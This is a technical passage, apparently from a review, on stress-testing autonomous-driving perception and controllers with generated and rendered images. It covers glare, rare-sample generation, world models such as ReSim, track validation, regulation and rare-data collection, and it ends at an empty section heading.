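The 600 failures were 81 collisions and 519 lane departures. The same four networks failed 31 times under the simulator's built-in conditions. The often-quoted ratio of about 20 to 1 probably overstates the benefit, because the generated conditions also allowed more drives.

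Image quality is a bigger concern. More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, which people rated the least realistic of the three methods. Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations: unrealistic images may mislead the networks, and these images were also the furthest from the training data. The other two methods still produced 189 failures in 72 drives, six times the simulator's total.

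Other results suggest that the generated images contain more than artefacts. After further training on a mixture of original and generated images, the networks made 35% fewer errors on average in the simulator's built-in conditions, and up to 82% fewer in the simulator's own fog, which the generator had not produced. In a smaller trial in CARLA, a driving system with three cameras and a laser scanner ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles when the camera images were repainted, and did neither with the ordinary images.

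### What the filter and the mask remove

To check the filter, Baresi and colleagues showed people pairs of original and repainted frames and asked whether the road was the same. On 87 of the 108 pairs, at least two-thirds of the people agreed.

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper's headline error rate of 3% is the share of all 87 pairs that the filter wrongly accepted. The bottom row matters more to a tester worried about missing conditions, because 16 of the 36 rejected frames, or 44%, showed the right road. If that share held for instruction-editing alone, the filter would have thrown away good images amounting to about a fifth of all the images that method produced.

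Discarding frames at random would only waste computing time, but the filter's losses are probably not random. The filter relies on a network that finds the road in each frame. Glare that keeps the controller from detecting the edge of the road may also keep that network from detecting it, so the filter could discard the frames on which the controller is most likely to fail.

Inpainting avoids most rejections by leaving the road pixels untouched, so it cannot draw glare across the road or wear away a lane marking. Baresi and colleagues also excluded snow and rain from their list, since a slippery road may call for different steering. None of the 52 names on the list refers to glare, damaged markings or a camera fault. "Sunset" might have produced some low sun, but it was not among the nine conditions they drove in.

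Checking generated pictures against the prompt can have a similar effect. In the pedestrian method that Song and colleagues describe, a second model keeps only pictures that match the text. A half-hidden pedestrian in poor light may match "pedestrian" less well than one in full view, so may fail the check.

### Letting captions suggest the conditions

Baresi and colleagues wrote their list of conditions themselves. Wiles and colleagues had earlier used captions of misclassified images to find conditions automatically, and they needed far fewer images to find failures when the prompt included a good description. They generated 1.4 million images from a plain prompt to collect 20 images of flies that the classifier mistook for bees, but only 2,800 when the prompt put the fly on a flower. For crayfish mistaken for a chain-link fence, adding a net to the prompt cut the number from 4.3 million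 to 1,200.

The descriptions also worked with another generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier mistook none of the 30 images of plain flies for bees, but it made that mistake on nine of the 30 images of flies on flowers.

The automatic search in the same experiments missed a failure. For Persian cats, the search selected a green background, which raised the overall error rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. With a prompt for a Persian cat walking in the snow, the rate was 8.15%. A generator prompted for a realistic Persian cat seldom puts it in the snow, so the search had few or no such failures to caption. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the search is unlikely to find rare failures. They also warn that the method cannot prove that no failures exist.

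### Sampling rare images on purpose

A tester without a description can instead ask a generator for whatever it seldom makes. Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, developed a method of this kind for diffusion models. They add so much noise to a photograph that little of it remains, and let the model estimate the original in one step. The estimate is an average over all the images that could lie under the noise, so common features dominate it and unusual ones tend to disappear. The average distance between a photograph *x*<sub>0</sub> and its estimate *x̂*<sub>0</sub>,

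$$\ell(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x_0, \hat{x}_0)\big],$$

is therefore large for unusual photographs. Um and colleagues call it the minority score. They sort the training images into levels by this score and train a classifier to recognise the level from a noisy image. During generation, the classifier pulls each denoising step towards the highest level.

Recall against the most unusual real images rose from 0.35 to 0.45 on ImageNet and from 0.37 to 0.47 on brain scans, but fell from 0.16 to 0.10 on bedrooms. The generated bedrooms were more unusual than before but matched fewer of the unusual real ones.

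Later methods need less computation or work with text prompts. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) does not use the classifier, and *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) mainly starts from noise with a larger variance. *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (2024) adjusts part of the prompt's numerical representation as the image forms.

All of these methods define "rare" by the generator's own probabilities. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that an ordinary image, such as a dog on a white background, can be rare for a generator. They instead measure rarity with a separate vision network trained on 142 million varied images, and steer the generator towards images that this network scores as atypical. The table compares the methods on the real images that the network scores as most atypical.

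| Sampling method | Faces: recall | Faces: coverage | Objects: recall | Objects: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Um and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Self-guided | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Park and Um | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

On faces, the self-guided method has the highest recall, but by the coverage score, half of the atypical photographs have no similar generated image. Outliers can inflate recall, which is a particular risk for a method built to produce them. The comparison also favors Park and Um's method because the same network steers it and selects the test images.

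Low-density sampling can make glare more common in a generator's output, but only if the generator can already produce it. Atypical pictures also aren't necessarily dangerous. In a set of small object pictures, those the outside network selected as most atypical included many ostriches and stealth aircraft. These studies tested image quality and, in some cases, the value of the pictures as training data for classifiers, but none tested a controller in a closed loop.

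### Steering towards failures

A more direct approach is to search for images on which the network under test makes errors. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a car in a photograph unchanged and used a diffusion model to redraw the surroundings, with prompts such as glaring sun, fog, low light and reflections. At each denoising step, they also shifted the noise in the direction that increased a car detector's error.

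The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, by missing the car, misclassifying it or reporting objects that were not there. If this rate was measured on the 76 car images for which Zarei and colleagues give similarity scores, it represents only five failures. They do not separate the failures caused by glare from the rest.

Some of the images had uneven road markings that nobody had requested. A reviewer might discard these as drawing errors, but real roadworks also leave uneven markings. The review *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) raises the related objection that steering a generator towards danger may exploit a crude measure of danger and produce implausible scenes, so that better results on those scenes do not reduce real risk. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure coverage of rare events.

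Other researchers generate failures without generating images. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to produce whole failing trajectories, covering several kinds of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates sequences of observation errors that make a car collide with another at a junction. An engineer can learn from these sequences which errors would be dangerous, but still has to find out whether glare can cause them.

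### Conditions the generator never learned

A text-to-image model returns a picture for any prompt, even one with words it cannot interpret. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial system Midjourney often produced nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts with unfamiliar terms. The word "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, produced a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

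A tester would notice that painting at once. A prompt that mixes familiar and unfamiliar words is more dangerous because, as Simonen and colleagues observe, the familiar words dominate the picture. A prompt for a motorway filmed through a lens with an obscure fault might produce a clear motorway, and the tester would then record that the controller copes with the fault.

A condition counts as "never learned", though, only if it is missing from all of a model's training, not just its driving data. *FrozenDrive* (2026), a driving-scene generator designed to preserve the knowledge of a general image model, produced snowy streets from a text prompt although such scenes were new to it, but its tests of driving performance covered only rain and night. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* attributes Waymo's simulated tornadoes and snow-covered palm-lined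 roads to the underlying model's varied training videos, since Waymo's fleet had recorded nothing like them.

These examples weaken the claim that a generator can produce only conditions the fleet has recorded. They are less reassuring for glare. A model can learn what a low sun looks like from general videos, but the veiling and ghost images that glare causes depend on the lens, and most of those videos come from cameras other than the fleet's.

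### The same sun every time

A generator can also produce too little variety within a requested condition. Suppose the controller fails in glare exactly when the sun is directly behind the truck, which happens on 40% of real glare drives. If the generator always places the sun well above the truck, the controller will pass every glare drive, whether there are six or six thousand. If the generator always places the sun directly behind the truck, the estimated failure rate in glare will be 100% instead of 40%.

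The figures of Wiles and colleagues give a hint of such a narrowing. The classifier mistook 0.72% of the generated flies on flowers for bees, but only 0.0014% of flies from the plain prompt. If a share *f* of the plain pictures showed similar flies on flowers, those alone would produce an error rate of 0.72% × *f*, so

$$f \le \frac{0.0014}{0.72} \approx 0.2\%.$$

At most one plain picture in 500 would then show a fly on a flower, which seems low for an insect that people often photograph there. Alternatively, the longer prompt may have produced unusually confusing flowers. Either way, the images for one of the two prompts did not represent the range that its words describe.

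Replacing a diffusion model with a faster CycleGAN can further reduce the variety of scenes generated for a condition. A diffusion model can generate many different night scenes from one prompt by starting from different noise. A standard CycleGAN has no random input, so it turns a given frame into the same night scene every time. Baresi and colleagues wanted this consistency because a sky that changes from frame to frame would spoil a simulation. Training several CycleGANs per condition, each on a different version of the night, would restore some variety between drives.

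### Combinations

A generator that draws two conditions well separately may fail when they are combined. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no salt shaker. The generator drew the wrong object only 1.45% of the time with simple, unambiguous prompts, but they note that prompts with several related objects make mistakes more likely. Different kinds of input, such as a text prompt and an edge map, can also conflict, and *AtteConDA* (2026) proposes a way to suppress these conflicts.

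Baresi and colleagues tested only single conditions, so their results do not cover a case like low sun on a wet road. Their 52 conditions form 1,326 pairs, although many of these, such as Berlin with Tokyo, make no sense. Training a CycleGAN for every pair with one method would take about 5,500 hours of GPU time at the rate they report.

### Conditions nobody names

Testers can prompt a generator only for conditions they have thought of. Few would have thought of the aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted TaxiNet in the afternoon.

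*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, by Speth, Jasper and colleagues, presents a method meant to reduce this dependence on the tester's ideas. The tester fixes only the label, such as a type of traffic sign, and the method searches over the latent code, which determines the rest of the image. Starting from a random code, the search takes 20 small steps that each increase the classifier's error. For one sign classifier, it raised the share of failing images from 8% with random codes to 76%. Grouping the failing codes gives engineers sets of similar images, which they can use to try to work out the cause of the failures.

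Such a search can find a trigger that has no name, if some latent code produces it. The search also needs a generator that draws the subject well. Signs are simple and flat, but when Speth and colleagues tried the method on small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, their generator produced only blurred images, so they could not test a classifier on them.

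## Experiments that combine learned images with physics-based rendering

Prompting a generator for low sun helps only if it has learned what low sun looks like. A physics-based renderer instead computes an image from specified shapes, surfaces, lights and camera properties, so a tester can set the sun's height even if no camera has ever recorded those conditions. The tester can also control the wear on a lane marking or a scratch on the lens, if someone has programmed the effect.

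Take the car driving west towards a stopped truck again. Its camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the truck is 4 metres high, and the sun is straight ahead at an angle *e* above the horizon. The truck's top edge is 2.5 metres higher than the camera, so the truck hides the sun once the distance *d* satisfies

$$d \le \frac{2.5}{\tan e}.$$

With the sun at 5 degrees, the truck covers it at 28.6 metres. The simulated car in the braking studies needed about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If glare hides the truck until it covers the sun, the controller has about 3 metres, or less than a fifth of a second, to notice the truck and start braking. At 4 degrees it has about 10 metres. At 6 degrees the truck doesn't cover the sun until 23.8 metres, so the car hits the truck. A tester with a renderer can find that boundary by moving the sun one degree at a time, which would be very hard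 to do with a text prompt.

Rendered images tend to look artificial, and a controller trained on real images may behave differently because of it. Researchers therefore try to use a renderer to set the conditions and a learned model to produce the appearance. They can add rendered scenes to the generator's training data, repaint rendered frames with a generator, or create the scene with a generator and then apply a model of the lens and sensor.

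### Rendered scenes in the training data

A tester can combine learned images with physics-based rendering during training by rendering scenes that the recordings lack and storing each with its render settings. The generator trains on both rendered and recorded scenes, with the settings as an extra input. For glare, the tester might render 10,000 CARLA scenes with the sun below 10 degrees and add them to a fleet's midday recordings. After training, the tester uses the generator to produce an image of one of the fleet's own streets with the sun at 5 degrees.

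The training loss does not guarantee that the generator will draw low sun in real-looking scenes. A generator that draws low sun only in CARLA's streets and midday light everywhere else fits both sets of data perfectly, so only an experiment can show whether low sun carries over.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, ran such an experiment with dangerous driving instead of glare. Their world model, also called ReSim, trained on three sources:

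| Source | Clips | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDV (web videos) | 4 million | varied places and cameras, but no exact paths |
| NAVSIM (recorded drives) | 85,000 | careful human driving with exact paths |
| CARLA (simulator) | 88,000 | careful and dangerous driving with exact paths |

In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent driving program controls the car for one second, then a deliberately bad program takes over for the next four. The bad program steers off course, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and accelerates into the vehicle ahead. These dangerous clips make up about 1% of the total.

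### How ReSim works

ReSim starts from CogVideoX, a diffusion model that turns text into video. Yang and colleagues adapted it to take nine recent frames, an optional command such as "turn left", and eight points marking the car's path over the next four seconds. The model then generates video of those four seconds.

The standard training loss judges each frame separately, so a video can score well even if objects move unnaturally between frames. Yang and colleagues added a second loss that compares the changes. If *x*<sup>*i*</sup> is the true frame at step *i*, in compressed form, and *d*<sup>*i*</sup> is the model's version, the added loss is

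$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{s}\,\big\|(d^{\,i+j}-d^{\,i})-(x^{\,i+j}-x^{\,i})\big\|^2,$$

where *s* is the typical size of the change over that interval. They also made heavily noised examples more common in training. With little noise, the model can recover a frame by averaging its neighbours, which teaches it almost nothing about motion.

Training had three stages. The model first learned from the web videos alone. The other two sources were then added at low resolution, while most of the network stayed fixed and a small new part learned to follow paths. Finally, the whole network trained at full resolution.

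Yang and colleagues hid the path in half of the NAVSIM clips so that the model could also predict ordinary driving without one. They never hid it in the CARLA clips, because the swerves there can't be predicted from earlier frames, and training on them without the path might have distorted the model's predictions of normal driving.

### What the CARLA clips added

ReSim scored better than Vista, the open model that reproduced few real collisions, on nuScenes, which was not in the training data. ReSim's Fréchet Inception Distance was 5.2 against Vista's 6.9, and its Fréchet Video Distance was 50.4 against 89.4 (lower is better for both). The simulated clips may have had little to do with the improvement, because the two models differ in many ways and Yang and colleagues do not give these scores for a version of ReSim trained without CARLA.

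The other tests do include a version trained without CARLA. For the first two rows of the table, a separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video. The score is the distance between the estimated path and the one the car should have followed. Even real footage scores 0.58, because the estimates are imperfect.

| Test | Vista | ReSim without CARLA | ReSim | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
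| Path error on Waymo recordings, no path given | 5.68 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| Path error on Waymo recordings, path given | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Driving score after choosing between two paths | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 |

The simulated clips improved control in real-looking scenes from a dataset the model had never seen, but the paths in the Waymo test came from careful drivers. The CARLA clips also roughly doubled the number of training clips with exact paths, which could explain the better control even if the dangerous driving contributed nothing.

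Yang and colleagues had no real footage of the dangerous paths to compare against, so they asked 15 people to choose among videos from the three models. Each person answered 40 questions. ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the path, but these votes don't establish that the crashes in its videos would really have happened. Yang and colleagues did not replay real collisions, so ReSim's optimism bias remains unmeasured. Their examples of errors include a car that wrongly crosses a parapet.

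The last row of the table comes from 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving networks succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video of each proposed path, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other errors, scored the videos. Judging by the scores, ReSim chose the better path in about 79% of scenes, the version without CARLA in 74% and Vista in 63%. CARLA made a difference of about 14 scenes, part of which could be chance. Averaging the two paths gave a score of 66.8, well above Vista's.

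Yang and colleagues compared only the full set of CARLA clips with none, so their results don't show what share of simulated data works best, or whether the careful or the dangerous half helped more. CARLA's weather and time of day varied between clips, but they didn't test whether ReSim had learned to draw glare.

ReSim is also slow, taking two minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor to generate four seconds of video. At that rate, generating the 1,500 drives needed for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-500 failure would take about 16 days if each drive lasted 30 seconds. Yang and colleagues showed examples of a controller driving in a closed loop inside the model but did not measure failure rates there.

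### Repainting rendered frames

A generator can also alter the rendered images during the test, as Baresi and colleagues did with a driving simulator. To test glare, the simulator would render every frame with the sun at 5 degrees, and the generator would make each frame look like a photograph before the controller received it.

In the 2026 benchmark *Gen-NCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues replace the hand-built simulator with scenes reconstructed from recordings. They used Gaussian splatting to turn 47 nuScenes drives into three-dimensional scenes made of many small coloured blobs. To create a dangerous situation, they type a description, such as a white car crossing from the right. One model draws the object, a second turns it into a three-dimensional shape, and GPT-4o chooses its size and path. The simulator renders the altered scene from the car's current position, and a video diffusion model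 cleans up the image before the controller receives it.

This makes every object's position a parameter, but not the sun's height. The blobs take their colours from the recorded images, so the light generally stays as it was on the day of recording.

The cleaning step brought the images closer to real ones, reducing the Fréchet Inception Distance from 78.0 to 48.5, compared with 52.6 for an existing cleaning method. Four driving networks then attempted 300 scenarios in eight categories, and their average collision rates ranged from 85.0% to 87.6%.

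Those rates are hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues did not stage the scenarios with real cars. Some crashes may have been unavoidable, as nearly all were in the braking benchmark. Others may have happened because the images still looked wrong. After one of the networks, VAD, was trained further on Gen-NCAP's images, its collision rate in a different simulator, NeuroNCAP, fell from 90% to 85%. This suggests that VAD learned something useful from the images beyond their flaws, though NeuroNCAP also reconstructs its scenes from recordings.

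In one comparison, Li and colleagues gave two of the networks images from original recordings and matching generated images, then compared the paths they planned. Over three seconds, VAD's average error was 1.01 metres on the original images and 1.03 metres on the generated ones. Its planned paths led to collisions in 0.11% of cases on the original images and in none on the generated ones. Li and colleagues present equal or lower collision rates as a sign of fidelity. In a test meant to find failures, a lower rate is also a reason to check what the generated images leave out, although a difference this small may be due to chance.

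### When the generator removes the defect

A generator that makes rendered frames look realistic may also remove the condition the tester added. Gen-NCAP's cleaning model learned from pairs of flawed and clean videos. Some of the flawed videos were blurred, so the model learned to sharpen them. Li and colleagues show it restoring vehicles with motion blur, which real cameras record too. Such a model might also remove a haze of glare over a truck, but the researchers did not test theirs on glare.

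Suppose a tester renders 1,000 drives with low sun, and the repainting removes the glare from 95% of them. If the controller fails on 40% of the 50 drives that still have glare, the tester sees about 20 failures. Assuming that all 1,000 drives had glare, the tester calculates a failure rate of 2% instead of 40%. Multiplying 2% by the real frequency of glare, 0.5%, gives an overall rate of 0.01%, which is 20 times too low. The test records would not reveal the error, because they would list the sun at 5 degrees for every drive.

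The tester can guard against this by checking for glare in the repainted frames, not just in the settings. Forcing the generator to keep part of the frame unchanged also helps, but that part then keeps its artificial look.

### Adding the lens last

The order can be reversed, so that the generator draws a clean scene and a physical model of the camera adds the glare. A simple overlay is enough for dirt, but glare needs a model of how the lens spreads light. In simplified form, the final image is

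$$y = P\big(\min(1,\; a\,(k * x) + n)\big),$$

where *x* is the light arriving from the scene, *k* describes how the lens spreads the light from each point, *a* is the exposure, *n* is sensor noise, and *P* is the camera's later processing. The minimum represents saturation.

For the truck, the tester would proceed as follows:

1. Generate the road and truck in clear conditions, and convert the stored pixel values back into amounts of light.
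2. Add the sun at 5 degrees with its true brightness, which an ordinary image cannot store.
3. Spread the light with a pattern measured from the car's own lens, then apply exposure, noise, saturation and processing.
4. Repeat this for every frame, keeping the sun in the same direction as the car moves and hiding it when the truck covers it.

The generator has already finished, so no later step can remove the glare. The tester can also replace *k* with the pattern of a scratched or five-year-old lens without retraining anything.

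The generated scene may still be wrong, however. When the sun is on the far side of a real truck, the back of the truck is in shade and its shadow stretches towards the camera. A generator that produces only midday scenes would draw the truck brightly lit, with a short shadow. The lens model would then add the correct haze to a truck with the wrong lighting, and the contrast that the controller depends on would also be wrong.

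### Failures caused by the renderer

Renderers have blind spots too, because they can show only the effects that someone programmed. X-Plane, for instance, did not show light rain in the taxiing tests, and one CARLA study simulated "glare" by whitening the whole frame. Programmers may also simplify an effect because a more accurate calculation would be too slow.

Testing separately with a renderer and a generator reduces the risk of missing a failure, because each may produce drives that the other cannot. If *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of drives they can produce, the failures that neither can produce have probability *p*(*F* \ (*S*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *S*<sub>2</sub>)), which is never larger than the probability of the failures missed by either one alone. Passing every frame through both in turn has no such guarantee, because the second can remove what the first produced.

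A renderer can also cause failures that would not happen on a real road. A tester can check for this by running the same drives with and without glare, and with and without repainting. Suppose the controller fails on 10% of rendered drives without glare and on 50% with it. The failures without glare may come from the artificial look of the images. If the rates after repainting are 1% and 3%, the glare has lost most of its effect. Either the generator removed the glare, or the controller was reacting to how the renderer drew it. The tester would have to inspect the repainted frames to find out which, and only a test with a real camera can confirm that the failure is real.

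### From simulation to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) carried out such a check with a real car, though not with a learned generator, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the simulator, a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the hesitation lasted.

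A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and repeated them on the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
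| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 5 of 8 runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and 14 of 15 runs of safe cases (93.3%). In one run, the car hit the dummy.

This is good evidence that simulation can help testers choose what to try on a track. About eight people needed half a day to set up the experiment, and they could do around 25 runs in another half-day. If 2% of randomly chosen cases were unsafe on the track too, 25 random runwould include an average of 0.5 unsafe runs, whereas five in eight of the runs the team chose using the simulator were unsafe.

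The track results are much weaker evidence that a case which passes in simulation is safe. About 98% of the simulated cases passed, so even a small failure rate among them matters. If the unsafe 2% fail on the track 62.5% of the time, they contribute 1.25 percentage points to the real failure rate. The passing cases would contribute about as much if only 1.3% of them failed in reality. Five clean track runs of clearly safe cases cannot rule that out, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

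Individual runs also differed considerably from the simulation. In the one surprising case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured from its centre, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. In repeated runs of another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

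The study provides little evidence about camera images, because Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner. The team replayed the six unsafe runs and attributed four to poor planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement, and one, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. A simulator can reproduce planning errors without realistic lighting.

Newer comparisons do involve camera images. They include Google DeepMind's restaging of dangerous robot behaviour with real props and the Wisconsin trials with a pedestrian dummy, but they tested learned world models without a physics-based renderer. Neither these comparisons nor the ReSim and Gen-NCAP experiments show that combining learned models with physics-based rendering exposes more failures that also occur in reality.

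### Official rules for simulation evidence

Regulators have begun to set conditions for using simulation as evidence of safety. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

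The rules consist of two documents. One is a UN Regulation, under which participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It could enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

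The other document is a Global Technical Regulation. Its draft combined simulation with track and real-world tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. A proposed amendment of 10 June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The draft also requires manufacturers to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a blog post by rFpro, which sells simulation software.

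Both documents rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much will therefore depend on how approval authorities judge a toolchain's documentation. A manufacturer can declare only the gaps it has found, such as a generator that produces no rain.

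The European Union regulates automated driving systems under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which includes criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. According to Song and colleagues, EU approval rules require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing a toolchain's credibility. An amendment to the regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking.

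Driver-assistance systems come under a separate United Nations regulation, No. 171. It too has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which sets the EU's general rules on virtual testing for vehicle approval, requires a physical test to show that the model's results are comparable with real ones. The approval authority receives a validation report and may require a new validation if a later change to the model or software is likely to invalidate that report. Retraining a learned generator could well be such a change. The choice of physical tests matters just as much, because a generator that cannot produce images of a low sun could pass the comparison if every physical test took place at midday.

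## Collecting real data where the generator is weak

A team whose recordings all come from midday drives can go out and record a low sun. Some of the new images can then train the generator, and the rest can show whether it has learned. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the gaps, by looking for real frames that the generator reconstructs badly and by counting how often each condition appears in the recordings and in the generated images.
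2. Choose which gaps to fill first.
3. Record the missing condition on the road, or stage it.
4. Retrain the generator on part of the new recordings.
5. Test it on real examples that it has never seen.

The first step needs both counts because the repair depends on whether the recordings contain what the generated images lack. If the recordings contain hundreds of glare drives and the generated images show none, the fault probably lies in training, guidance or filtering, and more glare drives may not help. If the recordings contain none either, somebody has to collect them. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) reports counts of this kind for nuScenes, whose training scenes contain no three-point turn, although one appears in the evaluation scenes. Fourteen training scenes show the car setting off again after a full stop, but those frames make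 up only 0.28% of the training samples.

For the second step, a team can multiply how often a condition occurs by the controller's failure rate in it and by the harm a failure would do. In the running example, glare occurs on 0.5% of drives and causes a failure on one drive in 500. If snow occurs on 2% of drives and the controller fails on 1% of those, snow causes a failure on only one drive in 5,000, although it is four times as common as glare. The team rarely knows the failure rate in a condition it has never recorded, so it has to use a rough estimate from a renderer or assume the worst case.

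### How many drives it takes

Thirty real examples are enough for a first check of the generator's coverage. For a condition seen on 1 drive in 10,000, the expected number of ordinary drives needed is

$$30 \times 10{,}000 = 300{,}000.$$

That gives 30 examples on average. A 95% chance of at least 30 takes about 400,000 drives.

A trigger is a rule that picks out drives likely to contain the wanted condition. A trigger for low sun might pick westbound drives in the last hour before sunset under a clear sky. If the condition appears on 1 in 10,000 drives overall and is 100 times more likely on the picked drives, it appears on 1 in 100 of them, so collecting 30 examples takes about 3,000 picked drives.

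How much this saves depends on what the team does with the trigger. Write *c* for the condition and *T* for the event that the trigger picks a drive. Then

$$P(T) = \frac{P(T \cap c)}{P(c \mid T)} \le \frac{P(c)}{100\,P(c)} = \frac{1}{100},$$

so the trigger picks at most 1 ordinary drive in 100. A fleet that simply waits for it still has to make at least 300,000 drives to get 3,000 picked ones. It saves storage and reviewing time, but no driving. A team that sends cars west at sunset saves the driving too.

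### Searching recorded drives

Large fleets may already have recorded the condition without anyone knowing where in the recordings it appears. *SMc2f* (2026) describes searching petabytes of recordings by hand as too slow and costly, and presents a method for searching them using a written description.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of 4,021 rare driving scenes. Waymo used rules based on automatic labels to search for events such as a cyclist losing control or a vehicle cutting in sharply, and a language model to search for unusual objects. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then accepted 30% of what it had found, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles, or 1 mile in 3,000.

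None of the published search rules includes glare, worn markings or camera faults. Other rules, such as the one for pedestrians crossing in poor visibility, may have picked up some low-sun scenes, but a tester could not count on that.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do list glare in *nuReasoning*. They split recordings from the driverless-car company Motional into more than 100,000 clips, and a language model scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. Experts checked the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed about 82% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips.

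Their scoring rule requires that an unusual condition change the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This suits a dataset about driving decisions, but it could remove the clips a safety tester needs. If glare hides a pedestrian at the kerb and the car drives past without slowing, the clip may get a low score because the car's behaviour did not change.

Another approach is to measure rarity. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) extracts scene elements from written descriptions of driving scenes and scores an element higher when it appears in fewer descriptions. The researchers selected 1,000 scenes after a manual check. An element that no description mentions gets no score, so the method depends on what the writers of the descriptions noticed.

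### Rare examples and hard examples

An experiment at Waymo suggests that collecting whatever a model currently gets wrong can waste effort. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare objects, which a model handles badly because it has seen few of them, from hard ones, such as a distant car that is mostly hidden. More data helps with rare objects but does little for hard ones, because the information is missing from the scene itself.

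Researchers trained a vehicle detector on a tenth of a labelled dataset and used several methods to choose about 3% of the remaining vehicles for people to label. Their own method fits a model to estimate how probable the detector's internal features are for each vehicle, then selects the vehicles with the least probable features. Vehicles longer than 7 metres served as a known rare group.

| How the vehicles were chosen | Share longer than 7 metres |
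|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Several detectors disagree | 13.7% |
| Detectors disagree, hard cases removed | 24.6% |
| Improbable features | 30.6% |
| Improbable features, hard cases removed | 31.9% |

Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the vehicles that the detector got most wrong, using the true labels to find them. After retraining, the detector's average precision on long vehicles was 34.1%, slightly lower than the 35.5% from choosing at random. They report an improvement of about 31% on rare vehicles over a conventional baseline when they used their own method with a strong automatic labeller for the remaining vehicles.

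The detector used a laser scanner, so the figures do not carry over directly to generated camera images, though the distinction probably does. A generator may reconstruct a frame badly because it has never learned glare, or because the frame is full of fine leaves that any generator would blur. A team that collects every badly reconstructed frame could therefore end up with many images of trees. Some of the rarest vehicles in the Waymo data were also labelling errors, so someone has to check the collected frames before retraining on them.

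### Where a world model lacks evidence

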